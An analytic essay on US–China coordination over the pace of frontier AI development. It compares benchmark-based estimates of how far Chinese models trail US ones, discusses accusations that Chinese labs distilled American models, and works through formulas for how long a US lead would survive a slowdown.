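Chinese officials objected to Amodei's September essay, in which he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China, stop smugglers, and end Chinese use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fearmongering and confrontation, and called for open and inclusive development.

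State media made the same case at greater length. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report for the *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who saw no real disagreement between Amodei and American officials such as Mike Johnson, who had rejected a moratorium. They thought both sides wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

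The containment reading is partly fair. Amodei does want to slow China whether or not it agrees, and he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, recognized the difficulty that Amodei accepts pacing will eventually need Chinese cooperation while asking his government to withhold the chips that Chinese labs need. But the containment reading leaves out the first step, which binds only Anthropic and other companies that adopt it. Ma's prediction also looks a little too strong after Anthropic put off its pretraining.

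The *Global Times* chose its experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think. Singer thinks Beijing's refusal reflects current politics and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Chinese suspicion of Anthropic also started earlier. In June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the major labs to slow down or pause for a time. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale only days before, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

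#### Talks between the governments

The two governments kept talking despite all this. In May their delegations discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The announcement preceded the dialogue on superintelligence that Scott Bessent described in November.

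So American demands for tighter chip controls haven't stopped China from negotiating. But none of these arrangements limits how fast anyone develops AI. Both governments can want to keep terrorists away from powerful models, and to hear about each other's accidents, while building as fast as they can.

Britain may offer another route. The DoNews article reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a global regime for AI safety and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement. China, a G20 member, might more readily accept a British proposal than one from an American company that wants to cut off its chip supply.

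### What Chinese labs have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and be more open about risks. The commitments did not limit how capable models could be, so DeepSeek broke no promise to hold back when it released R1 only weeks later.

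Zhipu had gone further in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, it joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. This promise did not depend on what rivals did. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that date. Under its new name, Z.ai, it later released GLM-5.2, the model that refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's tests.

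In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines that no model should cross. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. An agreement would need thresholds like these, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

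Outside graders rate Chinese labs poorly, but they rate some American ones about as low. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI also got a D, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that does careful work but doesn't publish it would score badly.

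Tests of the models are harder to dismiss. CAISI easily jailbroke an updated R1, and Kimi K3 helped government testers with hacking tasks. An American negotiator therefore has little reason to rely on a Chinese lab's word about safeguards.

A Chinese negotiator has a similar complaint, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. Neither side has yet kept a burdensome promise to limit capability for long enough to give the other much confidence.

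### What outsiders could check

An agreement would therefore have to depend on inspection, and some promises are much easier to check than others. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and thinks it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

| Promise | What an inspector would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A published model refuses dangerous requests | The weights, which anyone can download | Users can remove the safeguards afterwards |
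| No very large training run | Chip counts, electricity use and visits to data centres | Labs can rent chips in other countries |
| No use of a new model to build the next one for a set time | Computing logs and access to staff | Someone trusted by both countries has to work inside the lab |
| No release above an agreed capability | The released model and an agreed test | The lab may hold a stronger model in private |

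DeepSeek's own figures show where inspection would work and where it would fail. On a cluster of 1,000 chips, the GPU-hours it reported for V3 and for the later stages that produced R1 come to:

V3: 2,788,000 / 1,000 = 2,788 hours, or about 116 days

R1's own stages: 147,000 / 1,000 = 147 hours, or about 6 days

An inspector who visited once a month would find the first run in progress three or four times. The second could start and finish between visits. A ban on large training runs could have stopped V3 but not the step from V3 to R1, which produced the jump in reasoning. (DeepSeek also ran many smaller experiments, and a pattern of those might have given it away.)

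Embedded evaluators could detect the shorter run because they would see the logs and talk to the researchers. Anthropic's first step is therefore relevant to China, because if evaluators can work inside an American lab without leaking its secrets, negotiators will have a tested method to propose. Getting METR into DeepSeek's offices would still be very hard. A Chinese institute might do the work instead, but American officials would have to trust its reports, and Beijing would have the same doubts about METR's reports on Anthropic.

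### A condition that nobody expects China to meet

If Amodei thinks China will almost certainly not join a pause, his promise to join one may mean very little. A company can get credit for offering to stop when the whole world stops, without ever having to stop. Anthropic's more concrete steps, the waiting period and the pretraining delay, did not alarm investors. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them. Shares move for many reasons, but the rise gives little reason to think investors expected the steps to cost the company much.

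A small chance of a long pause can still be worth something. If there is a 5% chance of a two-year pause, the expected delay is:

0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months

That is slightly more than Lifland's estimate for the 14-day wait. (The 5% is invented, and Amodei gave no figure.) The chance can also change, and doubling it to 10% would double the value, so it matters a great deal whether the person making the offer works to bring about the condition.

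Amodei helps in some ways: Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he supports Burnham's effort. His demands for chip controls are harder to judge, because the controls add to the delay he can force on China but may make Beijing less willing to agree to further delay. Bessent argues that China negotiates only because it is behind. If so, the controls make a deal more likely. The 2026 talks fit that account reasonably well, but they were about hotlines, so they are a poor guide to whether China would accept a pause.

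Pacing also faces obstacles within the US. Leicht points out that Donald Trump has shown no interest in it, that some argue he could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating, and that not every American developer supports pacing. Leicht thinks the world would face almost as much risk if even one major developer stayed outside an agreement as it would with no agreement. The US therefore can't yet offer China a verifiable pause, and American labs that blame Beijing for the lack of one are skipping the domestic obstacles that have to be resolved first.

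### Slowing down first

Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

A pause of this kind requires a sacrifice, which makes it a more believable signal than an offer to stop if everyone else does. The calculation above suggests that a short pause would not hand over the lead, as Amodei fears it would. If the US is nine months ahead and stops for three, it is still six months ahead when it starts again, even if Chinese labs never slow down. The danger is that Beijing would keep talking for as long as the pause helped it. A published end date would limit that danger but make the signal somewhat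 less believable.

*America First*, an essay on the same question, asks whether the US could control the pace of AI development alone. It points out that coordination is necessary only if China might otherwise overtake the US. How soon that could happen depends on how far behind Chinese labs are and how much of their progress comes from copying American models.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety needs. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei thinks that in an optimistic scenario his measures could provide one or two extra years, with a smaller chance of more. He has written that even this could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead and chip controls might together provide a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that no plausible lead is long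 enough. If he is right, the US can't get enough time by staying ahead of China or cutting off its supply of chips, so Chinese consent is essential.

#### What a Chinese release would mean

Until there is an agreement, a strong Chinese release breaks no promise and, on this view, gives a Western lab no new right. It is only evidence of how far ahead the democracies are. DeepSeek owed nobody any restraint when it released R1, but by Anthropic's estimate R1 had sharply cut the democracies' lead, which would have left them much less time for pacing.

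An agreement would change that. Suppose both countries limit releases to a score of 110. No one would then have reason to respond to a Chinese model at 108, however much attention it got. A Chinese model at 113 would be a breach, and American labs could reasonably claim the right to release up to 113 while the two governments argued about it. If they went to 125 to restore their lead, China could complain of a breach too, and the agreement would probably be over.

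## How far behind Chinese labs are and how much they copy

Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Estimates of that lead from 2026 include both three months and eight months. They differ mainly because they use different tests, so a restraint rule that depends on the lead has to specify how to measure it.

### Turning scores into months

To calculate a lag, take the best Chinese model's score k on some test and find the date T(k) when a Western model first scored at least as high. On day t, the lag is:

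lag(t) = t − T(k)

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. The scores came from the Progress Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a Chinese lab publishes a better model, so measuring it on the day of a Chinese release gives the lowest figure. Counting hosted models would have put the initial lag at about 52 days, because Moonshot had offered Kimi through its own service since late October.

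Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In September, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

That is how long ago closed models reached the open models' present level. Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would reach the closed models' present level in only 3.1 months.

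A lag in months can also hide how far apart the models are. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison reported. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag on the Progress Index had grown by only a month since the weights came out. (Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index from time to time, which could account for some of the difference.)

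### Five lags for one model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and testers have put it anywhere from two to eight months behind.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, ran it on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability:

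p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model closest to V4 Pro. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

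The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It used 70 short tasks and simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The programmer yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Intelligence Index.

| Measure of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
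|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

#### Public and private tests

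When a test's questions are public, developers can tune a model to them, or the answers can end up in its training data. CAISI therefore included two tests it considered uncontaminated: the semi-private part of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software between programming languages.

V4 Pro scored lower than Opus 4.6 on the ARC test (46% to 63%) and on PortBench (44% to 60%). But it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and came within a point of it on GPQA Diamond. A tester who used only those four public tests would have concluded that DeepSeek had caught up with a two-month-old model.

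Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public. The mathematics contests are now too easy to separate good models, since both models scored above 90% on all of them. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, while CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores.

*How far behind are open models?*, a wider comparison posted on LessWrong, found much the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A reader of the post pointed out that in November 2025 METR had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 could complete tasks about as long as those Claude 3.7 Sonnet could, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than eight months old. Days earlier, Epoch AI had put the average lag of open models at around three months.

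CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar split. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. In mathematics it was level with the best American models, though CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. Overall, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, while yaroslavvb's method gave a lag of 3.4 months.

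CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so Chinese readers may doubt its neutrality. But it fixed its list of tests in advance and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result.

#### Price

An attacker using a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. It gave every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison does not include these extra attempts.

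Extra tokens can be worth a lot. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take people 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. The length of task that models could manage had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about:

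5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months of progress

That is more than open models' 5.7-month lag in the same study. But a bigger token budget doesn't always help. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps, then got stuck with tokens still unused.

In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By May 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

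#### Released and internal models

Raschka adds that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between the labs themselves is:

lag between labs = public lag + months the Western lab waited − months the Chinese lab waited

If a Western lab kept a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese lab published its own after one, a public lag of three months would mean a lag of six between the labs. (These figures are invented.)

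On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on Chrome's browser engine, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, the best public model in its comparison. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, scored 57.2%, so GLM-5.2 trails it by nearly twice as much as it trails GPT-5.5.

Restraint about releases can therefore make Chinese labs look closer than they are, because it narrows the gap between publicly released models even if no American lab slows its research. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese labs went ahead.

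### Estimates from 2026

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, but it leaves out any models that Chinese labs keep closed.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the index limited to hacking, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

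| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May | Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Open models, length of task | 4.4 months |
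| September | Epoch AI | Open models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 3 months |

Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months are compatible because they cover different models and abilities. A lab that fears misuse should care more about the hacking figure than about Kimi's general score.

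CAISI has also tested Moonshot's models, but without giving a lag in months. In November 2025, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% on exploit writing, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

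Moonshot's own results made K3 look much closer. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

A low hacking score can also be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. If that worked, the model's lag in hacking partly reflects restraint by a Chinese lab. The lag would then be a poor guide to what Moonshot could build, but still a good guide to how much hacking ability the published model adds to the world.

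#### Whether the gap is closing

In June, Dborin (2026) wrote in *Prediction* that a straight line through Chinese labs' shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take this projection very seriously. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months, and much of the apparent catching up came from coding. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of three months on the sister index.

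Other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap widened slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

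Comparisons over several years are also hard because benchmarks go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* splits the history into eras with different benchmarks, since the simple multiple-choice questions used in 2023 can't distinguish between today's models. A single trend line across several years mixes real catching up with changes in what the tests can detect.

### Where Chinese labs lead

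Chinese labs lead in open-weight models. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, at 323 on the Progress Index, which is 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro and about three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi. A rule that counts only open-weight models would therefore still have a higher ceiling if it included Chinese labs, as was the case after R1.

They have also led on some narrower tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the evaluator Arena had rated Kimi K3 above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which is building the parts of websites and apps that users see. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%.

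That lead is less than a point, and Z.ai announced it itself. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. But in July, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Even if the two testers ran ExploitBench somewhat differently, a lag in one dangerous ability can evidently shrink very fast.

In October the Chinese lab Moonshot came close to the top of the Intelligence Index, a general ranking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi 55, and Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. Under a strict matching rule based on this index, counting Moonshot as a rival would have raised Anthropic's ceiling from 53 to 55. That would not have mattered, because Anthropic was already selling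 Opus 5.5. The ceiling for OpenAI and Google was 58 either way.

### How much of the progress is copied

To distil a stronger model, a lab sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. The lab avoids most of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like, but still needs a capable base model and a lot of computing power.

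In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American models in this way. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed roughly 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's share was about 1%, but 150,000 good examples could make a real difference, since DeepSeek had used only about 800,000 selected examples in a late stage of R1's training. Anthropic could not see how much the answers improved anyone's model, only how many questions were asked.

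American officials made broader accusations later in the year. The Decoder reported in July that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data.

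DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It accepted that V3's training data, taken from the web, would have included text written by other AI models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

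#### What share it explains

Reuters' sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. One unnamed US official said Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them gave a percentage, and the word "much" in the House report is too vague to indicate one.

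Computing power offers a rough check. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year. If Chinese labs had a seventh of the computing for each model and were otherwise equal, they should trail by about:

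log(7.2) / log(4) ≈ 1.4 years, or 17 months

The measured lag on broad tests is 3 to 8 months, which is shorter than this calculation implies. The calculation is crude, but the difference suggests that Chinese labs have had substantial help or make much more efficient use of their computing. Possible explanations include distillation, published research, efficient engineering, and the American chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, which a count by country misses. Chinese labs may also put a larger share of their computing into a few big training runs.

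The pattern of test scores is weaker evidence. The Decoder thought K3's poor hacking results supported the accusation against Moonshot. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for attack code, because a lab copying their answers would then get few examples of it. But Moonshot may have spent little effort on hacking, and Z.ai's rapid improvement on ExploitBench suggests a Chinese lab can train a model to hack when it wants to.

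R1-Zero is the best evidence that Chinese labs don't depend entirely on copying, because no stronger model supplied or graded its reasoning. Copying may still have saved some labs months.

### Whether matching a copy is matching a rival

Suppose Anthropic has promised not to exceed its rivals' capabilities. OpenAI releases a model that scores 100 on some measure of capability, and a Chinese lab distils it into one that scores 95. Anthropic's limit was already 100 because of OpenAI's model. The Chinese model doesn't raise that limit, so Anthropic doesn't need to know whether it is a copy.

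The answer changes when Anthropic made the original. A lab's own models don't count towards its ceiling, but a Chinese copy of one would. Under a strict rule this does little harm as long as the copy is weaker than the original, because it then permits nothing that Anthropic hasn't already released. A rule with a small margin is easier to abuse. In an invented example, Anthropic may exceed its rivals by 2 points, and a Chinese lab always copies its latest model to within 1 point:

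| Round | Anthropic releases | Chinese copy | Anthropic may release next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 101 |
| 2 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| 3 | 102 | 101 | 103 |

Anthropic could say each time that it was only keeping up with a rival, when it was keeping up with copies of its own models. The same would happen if a French lab made the copies. A matching rule should therefore either have no margin or exclude models when a developer has good evidence that they were distilled mainly from its own.

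For someone who cares only about what is already available, a copy counts as much as any other model. An open-weight copy of a closed model even adds to what is available, because nobody can withdraw it.

The origin matters more for predicting what the Chinese lab will do next. A lab that reached 95 by its own methods can probably reach 105 without help, while one that got there by copying a model at 100 may find it much harder to pass 100. It could still do so by learning from several models and then adding its own reinforcement learning. Kimi K3, which is suspected of copying, beat its alleged source in front-end coding.

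A rule that discounted copied models would also need someone to decide which models are copies. American developers have the best records of who queried their models, but they are also the companies the rule is meant to restrain. They would have a reason to call a Chinese model a copy when they wanted tighter controls on China, and to call it an independent achievement when they wanted permission to match it.

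### How long a lead would survive a slowdown

Dependence on Western models matters most if Western labs slow down. The following calculation is illustrative, since nobody knows the right figures.

Let L be the lead in months, and let s be the pace of Western progress as a fraction of the Chinese pace. Each month China advances by one month's progress and the West by s, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s and lasts:

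L / (1 − s) months

With a lead of 6 months and Western labs at half the Chinese pace, that is 6 / 0.5 = 12 months.

Now suppose that a share d of Chinese progress follows Western progress and slows down with it. The Chinese pace falls from 1 to (1 − d) + ds. Subtracting the Western pace s leaves (1 − d)(1 − s), so the lead lasts:

L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months

If d is one half, a 6-month lead lasts 6 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 24 months. The table uses leads of 3, 6 and 8 months, which cover most of the range of current estimates.

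| Lead | Half pace, no dependence | Half pace, d = 0.5 | Full pause, no dependence | Full pause, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months | 16 months |

Estimates of how far Chinese labs trail US labs range from 3 to 32 months, depending on the test. How long the US lead would last if US labs slowed down depends as much on how much Chinese labs copy as on which test is used. If half of Chinese labs' progress depends on copying US labs, a 3-month lead would last as long as a 6-month lead would if they copied nothing. The belief that Chinese labs mostly copy is therefore in tension with the belief that the US can't risk slowing down.

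#### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is that Chinese labs can go on copying models that Western labs have already released. Suppose the help they get from a Western advance arrives only after a delay as long as the lead. In the example with a 6-month lead, Chinese labs would keep their full speed for the first 6 months, which would cut the lead to 3. Only then would they slow down, and the total would be:

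6 + 3 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 18 months

That is 6 months less than before. A complete pause does even worse under this assumption. Chinese labs would catch up after 6 months, as if they had copied nothing, because everything they needed to copy had already been released. Their dependence would show only when they tried to go further. If they benefit from new Western models within weeks, the original figure of 24 months is closer to correct.

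The formula also assumes that both sides were moving at the same speed before the slowdown. Mozilla's figures suggest that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months against 5.5. That would make s about 0.71 before anyone slowed down, and L about 3.1 months at the open models' pace:

3.1 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 11 months

On those trends, open models would catch up in about 11 months if Western labs did not slow down, and in about 5 months if Western labs halved their pace and open models did not depend on them. Dborin's line to zero is a good reason not to trust such extrapolations very far.

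The variable s is the pace of the best Western lab, so it barely changes if Anthropic slows down alone. The formula also doesn't distinguish research from releases. A lab that keeps working at full speed but releases less keeps its internal lead and loses its public one. It also gives Chinese labs less to copy, but this lowers d in its favour only if the withheld models stay secret.

Finally, the labs' rates of progress will not stay constant. China could spend more if it saw a chance to catch up, or slow down if its own labs became worried. If AI is speeding up its own development, slowing down would also set the leading lab back more than a fixed s implies.
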